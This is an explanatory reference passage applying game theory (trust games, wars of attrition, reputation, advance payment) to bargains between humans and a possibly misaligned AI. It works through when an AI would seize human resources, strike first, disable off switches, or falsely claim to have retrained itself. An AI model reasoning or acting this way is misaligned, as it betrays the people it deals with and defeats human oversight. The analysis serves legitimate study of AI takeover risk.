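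Kreps and Wilson analyzed this situation in a second version of their chain-store model. The monopolist faces one entrant repeatedly, and neither knows whether the other is strong. A strong entrant prefers to enter even if the monopolist fights every time. Weak players imitate strong ones. The first to give in reveals that it is weak, and its opponent largely gets its way from then on.

The result is a war of attrition, in which each weak player keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first. Each gives in at a random time, because its opponent would hold out until any time it could predict. Suppose that a player loses 1 per unit of time while fighting, that victory is worth *a* per unit of time afterwards, and that *t* is the time left. The player is willing to fight on if its opponent gives in at a rate of 1/(*at*), because the expected gain from winning the prize, *at*, then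 equals the loss from fighting. The prize shrinks as time runs out, so the rate has to rise. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it seems to be strong. Every weak player has given in before the end of the game, after which the fight continues only if both players are strong.

Suppose humans and an AI are in such a contest for up to 100 days. Each side loses 1 for each day of fighting, the winner gains 2 for each remaining day, and each side initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is tough. There is then a 50 per cent chance that they will still be fighting after 50 days and a 10 per cent chance after 90. The contest lasts 50 days on average, and a weak side's expected losses from fighting equal its expected gains from winning. If the AI instead began by thinking there was a 20 per cent chance that humans were tough, it would give in immediately half the time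 (this reference's calculations, using Kreps and Wilson's formulas).

A reputation could therefore reduce humans' need to attack early, but defending it would require large sacrifices. Humans might shut down valuable systems over a minor breach because ignoring it would make them look weak. An AI might persist with the breach for the same reason, even if both sides would have preferred to keep trading.

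Kreps and Wilson found that this kind of contest requires both players to have a lasting stake. When a monopolist meets a series of entrants of the same type, each playing only once, a weak first entrant nearly always stays out because it has no later rounds in which to use a reputation. An AI that its developers will soon replace may likewise have little reason to hold out, unless it cares about what happens to its successors. A superintelligence that expects to last would have much more reason to do so.

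### How an expected attack brings the AI's breach forward

Suppose human labour will be useful to the AI until round 50, but the AI expects humans to attack in round 30, before their chances get worse. Round 29 becomes the last round of trade, and the bargain unravels from there as it would from any other known end date. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that if AIs expect humans to eventually break a promise not to shut them down, the AIs do best to attack first.

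The AI might break the bargain even if it isn't sure that humans will attack. Suppose every payoff in the trust game is 1, δ is 0.99 and trade has no end date, but in each later round humans might attack instead of trading. If an attack only ended trade, the AI would honour the bargain as long as the chance of an attack in each round was below 49 per cent, the same limit as for an end date that neither side can foresee. But an attack could also destroy the AI or change its goals. If the AI considers that loss as bad as losing 10 rounds of trade, the limit falls to about 8 per cent, and at 100 rounds it falls to about 1 per cent. These figures were calculated for this reference on the assumption that a seizure by the AI would remove the danger of an attack.

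Each side's precautions can give the other a reason to act sooner. The economist Thomas Schelling called a related process the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", though Fearon notes that Powell has disputed whether it could occur between rational opponents. The process here does not depend on fear alone, because it starts from a shift in power that both sides foresee. It stops only at a date when neither side would gain by moving first, perhaps because the AI is still too weak to seize anything and humans still have a lot to gain from trade. If the AI knows that humans are planning an attack, its best time to seize may be as soon as it is strong enough to succeed.

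## Last rounds in which keeping the peace is also an equilibrium

The trust game unravels because its last round has only one equilibrium. If the two sides can also attack each other, the last round may have two, one peaceful and one violent. An AI that would lose more in a war than it could win prefers peace as long as humans keep it, and humans may be in the same position. But each side will fight if it expects an attack. The players can then base their choice between the two equilibria on how each side behaved in earlier rounds.

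### Rewarding cooperation with a better ending

In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1985) showed that a finite game can avoid unraveling when its last round has more than one equilibrium. If each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the single-round game, then under weak further conditions, a long enough game can sustain in equilibrium, on average, almost any outcome that gives every player more than it could secure alone.

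MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Repeated Games* give an example with two rounds. Each player has three moves, here called A, B and C. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Play B | 0, 5 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Play C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a single round, both playing A is an equilibrium worth 1 each, and both playing C is an equilibrium worth 3 each. Both playing B would bring 4 each, but either player could then get 5 by switching to A. Now suppose they play twice and plan to play B in the first round, then C in the second if both played B and A if either did not. A player who keeps to the plan gets 4 + 3 = 7, and one who cheats in the first round gets 5 + 1 = 6, so neither cheats, although both know that the second round is the last.

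The plan is credible because, in the second round, each player wants to do its part in whichever ending they have reached. It cannot produce 4 each in the second round, because there is no later round in which to reward or punish the players.

The better equilibrium in the last round does not have to bring either side any gain. In *MA3662 Lecture 14*, from a university course, the second game has one equilibrium worth 0 to each player and another worth −3 to each. The threat of playing the worse one supports a payoff of 4 each in the first game. Humans and an AI with nothing left to trade would be in a similar position if they could either leave each other alone, for a payoff of 0 each, or fight a war, for −3 each.

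In this reference's own example, such a round follows the five-round trust game, with every payoff and δ set to 1. In round 6, the AI and humans keep the peace if the AI has honoured every bargain, and go to war if it has not. In round 5, the AI therefore expects 1 + 0 = 1 over the last two rounds if it honours the bargain, and 2 − 3 = −1 if it seizes. It honours, so humans supply, and the same holds in every earlier round. Humans get 5 in total, instead of the 0 they would get without round 6.

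The threat does not have to grow with the length of the game. Smith (1995) explains in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* that players need the threat of a bad ending only for the rounds near the end. Before that, they can rely on the same punishments as in an endless game. In their later survey of these results, Benoît and Krishna argue that the other ways of sustaining cooperation in a finite game, including doubt about a player's type, also work by creating a threat at the end.

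The same threat can also support much worse outcomes. In the six-round example, the AI could plan to seize in round 5 and go to war only if humans withheld. Humans would supply anyway, because losing 1 is better than losing 3.

The threat also requires both sides to fight a war that neither wants. After a seizure in round 5, both would still be better off with peace in round 6, and the AI could point this out. If the AI expected this to persuade humans, the threat would not deter it.

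Smith also identifies the players whom no choice of ending can influence. Only one player needs to face reward or punishment at the end, because that player's conduct can then be used to reward or punish a second player, and so on along a chain. A player whom no such chain reaches gets the same payoff per round as in the single-round game, however long the game lasts. An AI that could win a war without losses or risk would attack in the last round whatever humans did, so that round would have only one possible ending and trade would unravel again.

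### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Salib and Goldstein use a model with this kind of choice to argue for giving AIs legal rights. They begin with current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company gains by replacing an AI that pursues its own goals with one that serves the company better, and the AI gains by resisting. Each side can attack the other or ignore it.

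| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| The AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. The numbers are illustrative and assume that a successful attacker can use what its victim would have consumed, that striking first is an advantage, and that fighting destroys resources, especially when both sides attack.

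Salib and Goldstein first consider giving the AI basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans still exploit the AI but treat it less badly, so the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and humans get 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to a war worth 1,000, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this peace depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to divide with the AI, which is too little to give it more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000.

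Their preferred solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that courts can enforce small trades. Each side gets 3 if both honour a contract, 2 if only one does and the court awards compensation, and 1 if neither does. The two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of honoured contracts, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 an attacker gets from a one-sided attack.

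Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that it would generally just increase the number of rounds required. That is true only if the players are patient. An endless series of contracts is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, which is more than 5,000 only if δ, the discount factor per round, is above 0.9994 (this reference's calculation). A yearly discount factor of about 0.80 is enough if each round lasts a day, but few human institutions would be patient enough if each round lasted a year.

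With enough trade ahead, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter does best to hunt the stag if he expects the other to do the same, and to hunt a hare otherwise. Similarly, long-run trade and mutual attack are both equilibria here. A player who keeps the peace while the other attacks gets 0.

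How much trust each side needs depends on how much more trade is worth than war. If peace is worth V in total, a player should keep the peace when the other player's chance of keeping it is at least 1,000/(V − 4,000). The table applies this formula, which was derived for this reference, to contracts worth 3 a round.

| Rounds of trade | Value of peace | Confidence needed to keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
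| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

When trade has only just become better than attacking, a small suspicion is therefore still enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to grow so large that such suspicions hardly matter. Where doubt remains, they think law can help each side learn what the other intends. They recommend giving AIs rights before they become dangerous, while humans could still exploit them instead, because a promise is more convincing when humans must give something up to keep it.

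They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These groups expect to keep living beside each other, so neither finding shows what would happen if everyone knew trade was coming to an end.

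### Three rounds, solved in two ways

Salib and Goldstein analyse a game with exactly three rounds in the appendix to their article. Each side gets 4 in a round when both honour their contract, and less if either breaks it. A one-sided attack leaves the attacker with 10 and the victim with 0, and a mutual attack leaves each with 2. Any attack ends the game.

Suppose both sides have cooperated twice and hold 8 each. If they both honour another contract in round 3, each finishes with 12. A player who attacks a cooperating partner finishes with 10, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a player who did not fight back would get 0 instead of 2.

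Salib and Goldstein choose the equilibrium of 12 each because they consider it risk-dominant, which in a game like this means it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or attack. But with these numbers, the two equilibria tie. Against such an opponent, cooperating is worth half of 12, or 6, and attacking is worth half of 10 plus half of 2, also 6 (calculated for this reference). The argument for 12 each therefore has to be that both sides prefer it, a reason Salib and Goldstein also mention.

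If both sides expect to finish with 12, cooperating in round 2 is also better than attacking and getting 10, and the same is then true in round 1. Backward induction therefore leads to peace in every round, although it ruled out trade in the five-round trust game.

The result depends on the model's rule that the payoff from an attack replaces everything the attacker has already earned. A player who has earned 8 and attacks in round 3 finishes with 10 rather than 18. The next table, calculated for this reference, compares this rule with one that lets players keep their earlier gains. Each figure is a player's final total if both sides cooperated in every earlier round.

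| Round | Earlier gains replaced: both cooperate | Earlier gains replaced: attack a cooperator | Earlier gains kept: both cooperate | Earlier gains kept: attack a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

When players keep their gains, attacking in round 3 gives a player a total of 18 instead of 12 if the other side cooperates, and 10 instead of 8 if it attacks. Both sides therefore attack, and each adds 2 to its total. If the other side cooperates in round 2, cooperating too leads to 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, less than the 14 from attacking. Attacking is also the better reply to an attack, so both sides attack in round 2 if they get there. The same reasoning applies in round 1, where mutual cooperation leads to 4 + 2 = 6, less than the 10 from attacking a cooperator. Both sides therefore attack in round 1, and each finishes with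 2.

The same choice determines what the 1,667 rounds in the main model count. If an attack wipes out earlier gains, a relationship that will last at least 1,667 rounds in total is safe even in its last round. If players keep their gains, the relationship is safe only while at least 1,667 rounds remain. An AI with fewer rounds left would gain more by attacking, so a known last round would unravel the peace.

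Salib and Goldstein's rule makes sense if payoffs measure what each side owns when the game ends, and a war would destroy what both have built up. An AI that had spent years buying computers might lose them all in the fighting. The rule fits less well if a war can't take the gains away. People saved by a vaccine have already lived extra years, and an AI that wants to discover primes keeps its discoveries as long as a copy of the list survives. Between these extremes, peace in round 3 is an equilibrium only if a war would destroy at least three quarters of what the attacker has earned so far, since 10 plus a quarter of 8 is 12 (calculated for this reference).

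### The limits Salib and Goldstein state themselves

Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation requires a game without a predetermined number of rounds. This is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where both sides cooperate in a game of exactly three rounds. The note describes what happens when players keep their gains. In the appendix, cooperation doesn't unravel because the last round is a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium.

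In another footnote, Salib and Goldstein describe a last round in which keeping the peace is not an equilibrium. AIs may expect humans to withdraw the basic protections one day. The footnote suggests modeling this as a series of rounds with the protections in force, followed by a final round with the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack in that final round, and because they expect this, they again have an incentive to attack from the start.

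They do not apply this ending to contracts, but it would fit the moment when humans have nothing left to sell. The two sides could then only attack or ignore each other. If the original payoffs still applied and earlier gains were safe, a one-sided attack would bring 2,000 more than peace, however much the two sides had traded before.

They also concede that no cooperation is possible with an arbitrarily powerful AI. An attack would take trivial resources and carry trivial risk of defeat, and the AI would need no help from anyone. Granting it rights would make no difference, and in their words, "We are dead either way." But they think an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to reach this point, because it would need cheap weapons that killed people, left resources untouched, and worked too fast for humans to destroy anything in response. They add that even a superintelligence might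 fall short, partly because comparative advantage could keep human work valuable to it.

### When a war would cost more than it could win

Once human work has lost its value, this last argument is gone, and peace has to rest on the cost of war alone. Suppose the AI would win a war with probability w, and the war would destroy a share d of all resources. If defeat leaves the AI with nothing, it can expect w(1 − d) of the total from fighting. It prefers peace if it already holds at least that much. The largest share that humans can keep without giving it a reason to attack is therefore

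1 − w(1 − d).

With Salib and Goldstein's even odds of winning and a war that destroys 20 per cent of what is at stake, humans could keep up to 60 per cent. The other rows show how that share changes as the AI grows stronger. All figures are this reference's own and only illustrate the formula.

| The AI's chance of winning | Resources a war would destroy | Largest share humans can keep |
|---|---|---|
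| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% |
| 95% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

War becomes less damaging to the AI as it grows stronger, because it is less likely to be defeated and can win with less destruction. Peace can remain an equilibrium for a long time, but the terms get steadily worse for humans.

Humans could still be rich with a small share of a much larger economy. If the economy grew to 1,000 times its present size, 0.2 per cent of it would be twice the size of today's entire economy. An AI that owned the other 99.8 per cent would be risking vast wealth for a tiny gain. This deters the AI only if growth makes humans' share small before the AI becomes strong enough to take it safely. If the AI gains its military advantage first, while humans still own most of the Earth's land and energy, it has the most to gain from taking their share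 at a time when doing so is already less risky.

Humans would also have to accept less than the largest share if they wanted the fear of war to protect earlier bargains. With total resources of 100, war is worth 64 to the AI in the row where it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If humans keep 36, the AI also gets 64 from peace, so it loses nothing when its misconduct leads to war. If they keep 30, it gets 70 from peace and would lose 6 by going to war. That would deter it from seizing anything worth less than 6 to it in the last round of trade.

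Salib and Goldstein propose defences that could keep an AI's expected losses from war high if the defences improved along with AI. They point out that an off switch does not have to be reliable to deter an attack, and neither does their system for destroying resources after a takeover. If a takeover would bring the AI 5 and the system could destroy things worth 100 to it, the AI would do better to keep the peace if the system had more than a 5 per cent chance of working (calculated for this reference). The best targets are things that matter much more to the AI than to people. Crippling chip production, for example, would do relatively little harm to humans, who can run most ordinary computing on older hardware.

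Salib and Goldstein hope that humans and AIs might eventually resemble rival superpowers, for which a serious war would be too destructive to contemplate. The comparison holds only if neither side can remove the other's ability to strike back. A superintelligence would have a strong reason to look for a way to disable the off switch and the destruction system, and could wait until it found one.

The threat to destroy chip factories deters the AI only while it depends on factories that humans can reach. An AI that could build and run its own factories in many protected places would have little to fear from losing the old ones. It would need the same abilities to replace human workers, so this deterrent may disappear at about the same time as humans stop being useful to it.

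## Payment in advance and observers who remain

The order in which the two sides act may give humans some protection even if they can no longer threaten anything the AI values. In the trust game humans supply first, which gives the AI its chance to seize. If the AI pays first, it has no promise left to break in that exchange by the time humans supply.

### Paying for zinc that does not exist yet

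Thompson uses this order in his bleakest case, where humans cannot punish the AI and it has only one opportunity to take anything from them. The AI cannot steal unproduced zinc, so humans first decide whether to produce a large surplus or only enough to live on. The AI then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. It steals any surplus it finds, but if there is none, it can still trade by paying in advance for zinc that humans produce afterwards.

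| What happens | Value to the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Humans produce a surplus and the AI steals it | S_a | 15 |
| The two sides trade | E_a | 10 |
| The AI ignores humans | I_a | 8 |
| Humans produce only enough to live on and the AI steals that | s_a | 2 |

In these illustrative examples, ignoring humans is worth 8 to the AI because it can use its resources elsewhere. Humans do best from trade, next best if left alone with a surplus, and less well if left alone with just enough to live on. They do worse if they lose the little they have, and worst if they lose a surplus.

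An AI that pays in advance has to wait for delivery, so trade is worth only βE_a to it, where β is its discount factor over the wait. It pays if βE_a is at least I_a, or

β ≥ I_a/E_a.

If trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 8, β must be at least 0.8. If human output loses value and trade is worth only 9, β must be at least 0.89. If trade is worth only 8, β would have to be 1, and since β is always below 1, the arrangement ends. An AI with a β of 0.95 stops paying a little earlier, when trade is worth less than 8.42. Humans can still produce something useful at that point, but the AI has better uses for what it would pay them.

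This ending does not undo the earlier bargains. In an example constructed for this reference, trade is worth 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8 to the AI in five successive rounds, and β is 0.85. After discounting, the first three trades are worth 10.2, 9.35 and 8.5, all more than 8, so the AI pays in those rounds and ignores humans in the last two. Both sides can foresee this from the start, but round 3 still goes ahead because that round's zinc alone makes the AI's payment worthwhile.

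### Caravans and credit

Thompson adapted his model from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a study of trade in west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland from the coast to buy ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns, and most villages had no defences, so a caravan could often take what it wanted and leave.

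Villagers responded by keeping little in stock. The rubber stayed in the forest until a caravan had paid for it, and delivery could then take months or years. The caravans mostly paid in goods that villagers soon used up, such as alcohol, tobacco and cloth, so a caravan could not come back and seize its payment. A caravan that was owed ivory also had a reason to keep the villagers alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

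Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, who rarely mention such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a major part of the trade. They mention it often in the second half, after Angola had banned the slave trade and caravans wanted ivory, rubber and wax instead. This fits the theory, because villagers could withhold rubber by leaving it unharvested, while caravans that wanted slaves could seize the villagers themselves. The evidence does not rule out other reasons for the change.

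Some villagers also had so many competing buyers that they could demand high prices, but Leeson expects that a caravan with no rivals paid villagers barely more than the minimum that made trade worthwhile for them. A single superintelligence would have no rivals either, so advance payment might stop it from robbing its suppliers but leave them no richer.

### What humans already own

Thompson assumes that the AI would rather ignore humans than steal the little they have. This is reasonable if the humans are miners with an empty warehouse, but much less so if they own most of the Earth's land, along with its cities and power stations. These already exist, so humans can't wait for the AI to pay before producing them.

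Leeson analyzes the same difficulty for villages whose wealth consisted of slaves and livestock. Let W be what the AI could gain by taking everything humans own. If W is greater than I_a, the AI's alternative to trade is robbery, and it pays in advance only if β ≥ W/E_a. If W is 9 and trade is worth 10, β must be at least 0.9. An AI with a β of 0.85 would have traded with humans who owned nothing, but it robs these humans. Once the value of trade falls to 9, the AI robs them however patient it is. Trade then ends in seizure, whereas in Thompson's version the AI only loses interest in trading.

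The vulnerable villages demanded tribute from caravans that came to trade. Leeson interprets the tribute as a risk premium that patient caravans paid and that helped cover the losses impatient ones caused. A caravan that had come to plunder refused to pay. Humans facing one superintelligence could not spread the risk this way, because no other buyer would make up for their losses.

In these one-shot models, the AI must choose between trading and stealing. An AI that stays around can trade first and steal later. Putting off a seizure for one round costs it (1 − β)W and lets it trade once more, so it waits as long as

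βE_a − I_a ≥ (1 − β)W.

If β is 0.95, trade is worth 10 and ignoring humans is worth 8, the AI leaves human property alone as long as W is at most 30. This limit falls to 11 when trade is worth 9, and to zero when trade is no longer worthwhile (calculated for this reference). Trade on credit can therefore delay the AI from seizing human property, but not prevent it.

Whatever the AI hands over before the end date can increase what it takes afterwards. Land, machines or a large endowment would add their full value to W. A vaccine formula is a better payment because the AI cannot take it back once humans have published it, and people who have already avoided a disease keep that benefit. The safest payments are therefore knowledge and things that humans use up quickly. These improve life before the end date but leave humans little to live on if the AI later takes the rest.

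### Who has to be trusted now

When the AI pays first, humans could keep the payment and deliver nothing. Thompson's humans always deliver, because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. But he also assumes that the AI gains more by ignoring humans than by taking so little, so it might do better to write off the debt. Leeson's caravans did not have this problem, because they had already made the journey by the time they discovered that a village had not delivered, and only the robbery itself would take further effort.

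The threat also fails if the AI is about to take everything anyway, because humans would then have no reason to fill its last order. The AI would therefore not pay for that order. If it responded by seizing their property one round earlier, they would have no reason to fill the previous order either. Trade would unravel again, this time because the AI could not trust humans to deliver.

Courts could prevent this because they can make a mining company deliver zinc it has been paid for, even in the last round. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs make contracts and sue would therefore let the AI rely on human promises, although humans could not rely on the AI's promises.

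Most work on deals with early misaligned AIs is about humans' difficulty in making believable promises, which Redwood Research treats as the main obstacle. In its central example, the AI helps with safety work and humans pay a foundation that acts for it, but most of the money stays in escrow until people can judge, perhaps years later, whether the AI kept the deal. Redwood Research also recommends paying at once when an AI can immediately show that a deal has improved its behaviour, partly because this builds a record of kept promises.

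Bargains that both sides can complete and check soon are also better for humans dealing with a superintelligence. This is because humans have reason to doubt its long-term promises, whereas with an early AI the problem is that the AI may doubt humans will ever pay. A vaccine that humans can test this year is worth more to them than a guarantee of protected territory next century. If the superintelligence pays in advance, they can test the vaccine before they deliver the zinc.

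### Relationships that outlast the bargain

None of this gives the AI a reason to spare humans after the end date. It might have one if it still wanted the cooperation of somebody else who was watching.

Economists have studied a similar problem in government debt, since no court can reliably force a sovereign state to repay. The traditional explanation for repayment is that a government that defaults cannot borrow again. *Sovereign Debt* (Aguiar and Amador, 2013) describes a well-known objection that Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff raised in 1989. A government that has borrowed as much as lenders will allow can refuse to repay and use the money to buy insurance abroad, paying the premiums up front. The insurance pays out in bad years, as new loans would have done. The government is better off defaulting, and because lenders foresee this at any debt limit above zero, they lend nothing.

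This resembles the end-date problem, because the government needs its lenders only for a while. The objection depends on insurers reliably paying. *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt* (Kehoe and Cole, 1994) compares bankers who must honour their contracts with bankers who can themselves default. In the second case, a government cannot simply take its money elsewhere, so a good relationship with its bankers has lasting value and can support large debts.

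In 1998 Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe gave another answer. A government may repay its lenders even if the debt relationship won't last, because it also has relationships with others, some of which bring benefits indefinitely. If a default shows that the government is untrustworthy in general, it can lose those relationships too. This risk lets lenders trust it with large sums, although borrowing alone would give it no reason to repay.

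The evidence for such spillovers from default is suggestive. Aguiar and Amador report that a large fall in trade often follows a default, and they cite evidence that foreign investment falls too. But output is on average 1.6 percentage points below its trend when a default begins, so the recession, rather than the default, may cause some of these declines.

The following version of the trust-game argument was constructed for this reference to make the assumptions explicit. The AI no longer needs humans and would gain W by seizing what they own. It also trades with another AI, the observer, and gains 1 from this trade in every round. The trade has no end date. The observer can see how the AI treats humans but is unsure whether it is committed or opportunistic. A committed AI would not seize what humans own, so a seizure proves that the AI is opportunistic. The observer refuses to trade with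 an AI it knows is opportunistic.

If δ is 0.99, future trade with the observer is worth 99. An AI that gives up its reputation loses that trade anyway, so it may as well cheat the observer in the same round. If cheating the observer brings an extra 1, the AI spares humans as long as W is no more than 98. It faces the same choice in every later round, so it keeps sparing them. The observer never learns its type, and humans are safe even though they have nothing to offer.

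The most doubtful assumption is that the observer, after seeing the AI rob humans, would permanently distrust it and stop trading. Even a known opportunist can be worth dealing with in an endless relationship, so the observer could conclude that the AI is opportunistic and carry on as before. The argument also fails if the observer knew the AI's type from the start, because a seizure would then reveal nothing. Advanced AIs might be able to examine one another's code, and then they would not need to use humans as a test.

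### Whether anyone would see it, and what they could withhold

The AI will spare humans only if the observers' trade is worth enough and a seizure puts enough of it at risk. Leaving aside any gain from cheating the observers as well, the condition is

W ≤ (chance that observers find out) × (share of trade they would then withhold) × (value of their future trade).

Suppose observers have an even chance of finding out, and would withhold a fifth of their trade if they did. If their trade is worth 99 in total, the AI spares humans only if W is below 9.9.

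A damaged reputation may also recover. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* models government borrowing when a government's hidden type can change over time. In the model, a government that defaults regains the highest possible reputation after a limited period without another default. If observers refused to trade for 50 rounds instead of forever, the AI would lose 39 instead of 99 (both figures were calculated for this reference). An AI could encourage observers to forgive it by retraining itself, or by claiming to have done so.

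*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that cooperation can depend on who sees it. In each round of its game, a donor can give up c so that another player gains a larger amount b. In the next round, the donor can receive from a different player. No two players meet twice, so the only reason to give is what others will think of the donor. If only the two players involved can see what happened, nobody gives in equilibrium. If everyone can see it and the game never ends, giving can be an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least c/b. Public reports from recipients can also be enough, as long as the players act on them.

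If the game has a known last round, nobody ever gives, even when everyone can see everything. Observers therefore cannot protect humans if the observers' own trade with the AI has an end date that both sides know. They would also have to rely on reports from humans, and an AI that had seized everything might control what humans could tell anyone else.

Other AIs of similar strength are the best candidates for observers. They would be close enough to see a seizure and could offer the AI a great deal. But they might also want the land and energy that humans own. If the AI offered to share these, the others could gain more from joining the seizure than from punishing it.

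Successors would probably have good records of what the AI had done. It is less clear what they could offer in return, particularly to an AI they had replaced. Redwood Research points out that an early AI cannot agree on terms with its successors in advance. It would have to guess what they would reward, and a successor that wanted humans' resources might prefer a predecessor that had already taken them.

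Unknown civilisations are the weakest candidates. They might not exist, might never meet the AI and would have to reconstruct what it had done. If the AI were certain to meet one in 1,000 years and discounted the future by 1 per cent a year, the trade at stake would have to be worth about 23,000 times as much as the seizure to deter it. If the AI did not discount the future but saw only a 1 per cent chance of ever losing trade in this way, the trade would still have to be worth 100 times as much (figures calculated for this reference).

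By then the AI would have had plenty of time to alter the records. Keeping some humans alive and well might be more convincing than any document, but a small population might be enough. Observers who did not know what the AI had promised could not tell that it had broken its word to everyone else.

### What a betrayal of humans would tell an equal

An observer might see the seizure clearly and still not care. Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that the same state often keeps some kinds of treaty much more reliably than others, and that its partners would be foolish to ignore this. They were replying to the view, held by many scholars, that breaking one treaty would damage a state's reputation for keeping all of them.

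In their theory, a state's breach of one agreement is evidence about whether it will keep another only if the costs of keeping the two rise and fall for similar reasons and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. A state that abandons an agreement it values little may still keep one it values more, because a small rise in costs can outweigh the value of the first but not the second.

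After the end date, humans' cooperation is worth nothing to the AI, so each of its other relationships is worth at least as much. By this reasoning, a powerful trading partner would learn almost nothing from the seizure, because it already knew that an opportunistic AI robs those who can neither resist nor offer anything in return. The partner relies for protection on its own strength and the value of its trade, and the seizure changes neither.

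The argument is weaker for observers who have no other evidence about the AI. Downs and Jones make an exception for new states, and illustrate it with a teenager who fails to build a website he was paid for. An employer who has known him for years concludes only that he is bad at programming, but if he has just moved into the neighbourhood, she may also decide not to trust him with the house keys. A civilisation meeting the AI for the first time would be like the employer who barely knows the teenager, and the AI's treatment of humans might be the most important thing it could learn about the AI.

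A betrayal of humans would also matter to observers who expect to become useless to the AI themselves. Weaker AIs that it was about to overtake would learn from its treatment of humans what it does with partners who have nothing left to offer. If they saw it seize everything humans owned, they would have reason to stop supplying it well before it stopped needing them. Their refusal would protect humans only while their work was worth more to the AI than human property, and the AI would need that work less each year as it pulled further ahead.

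## What people and language models do as a known end approaches

When both sides know which round is last, backward induction predicts no cooperation, while the reputation model predicts cooperation until shortly before the end. Economists have tested these predictions on paid volunteers since the 1980s, and in 2026 several research groups had language models play similar games.

### Borrowers with a reputation to lose

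The lending game that Camerer and Weigelt ran in 1988 is similar to the trust game. In each of eight rounds, a lender who kept the money earned 10. If the lender lent it and the borrower repaid, the lender earned 40 and the borrower 60. If the borrower defaulted, the lender lost 100 and an ordinary borrower got 150. In some sessions, about one borrower in three had payoffs that made repaying the better choice. Lenders knew this proportion but not which kind of borrower they faced.

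With these payoffs, a lender needs to be 79 per cent sure of repayment to make a loan in the last round. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the predictions of the reputation equilibrium for a borrower who has repaid every earlier loan.

| Round | Lenders lend | Ordinary borrowers repay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 81% |
| 5 | 64% | 65% |
| 6 | 64% | 58% |
| 7 | 64% | 44% |
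| 8 | 64% | 0% |

Experienced players behaved roughly as predicted. Lenders lent freely at first and less often later, while ordinary borrowers repaid early loans and defaulted more and more as the end approached. The match was not exact, and Camerer and Weigelt explained the gap by supposing that players already believed about 17 per cent of the borrowers with ordinary payoffs would repay anyway.

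Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, repeated the experiment with similar results. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, people did not adjust as the equilibrium predicts. The general pattern of early trust and late default therefore has better support than the equilibrium's exact probabilities.

### How people learn to defect earlier

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied how much doubt players had about their partners. In groups of 14, each person played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. One group changed partners every ten rounds. A second changed every round, so a reputation was useless. A third also changed every ten rounds, but players knew that each partner had a 50 per cent chance of being a computer playing tit-for-tat.

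People cooperated more with a lasting partner than with a series of strangers, and most of all when the lasting partner might be the computer. Cooperation with lasting partners dropped near the end. These results fit the reputation model. But some people also cooperated with strangers, when they had no reputation to protect. Neither theory predicts this for players who care only about their own payoffs.

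The best evidence for backward induction comes from watching the same people play many games. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which games lasted four or eight rounds and the temptation to defect was stronger or weaker. Beginners cooperated more in some of these games than in others, although backward induction predicts no cooperation in any of them. With practice, most people settled on cooperating until a certain round, or until their partner defected, and defecting from then on. Among pairs that cooperated at all, the first defection came earlier as players gained experience.

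Earlier studies disagreed about whether experience reduces cooperation. According to Embrey and colleagues, this is because people learn both to cooperate at the start of a game and to stop sooner at the end, so total cooperation can rise or fall.

The unraveling is slow because each player learns from being betrayed and then tries to defect one round before the next partner does. A superintelligence could work out the whole sequence before round 1 without this practice, so slow human learning is little reason to expect a delay in a bargain with one.

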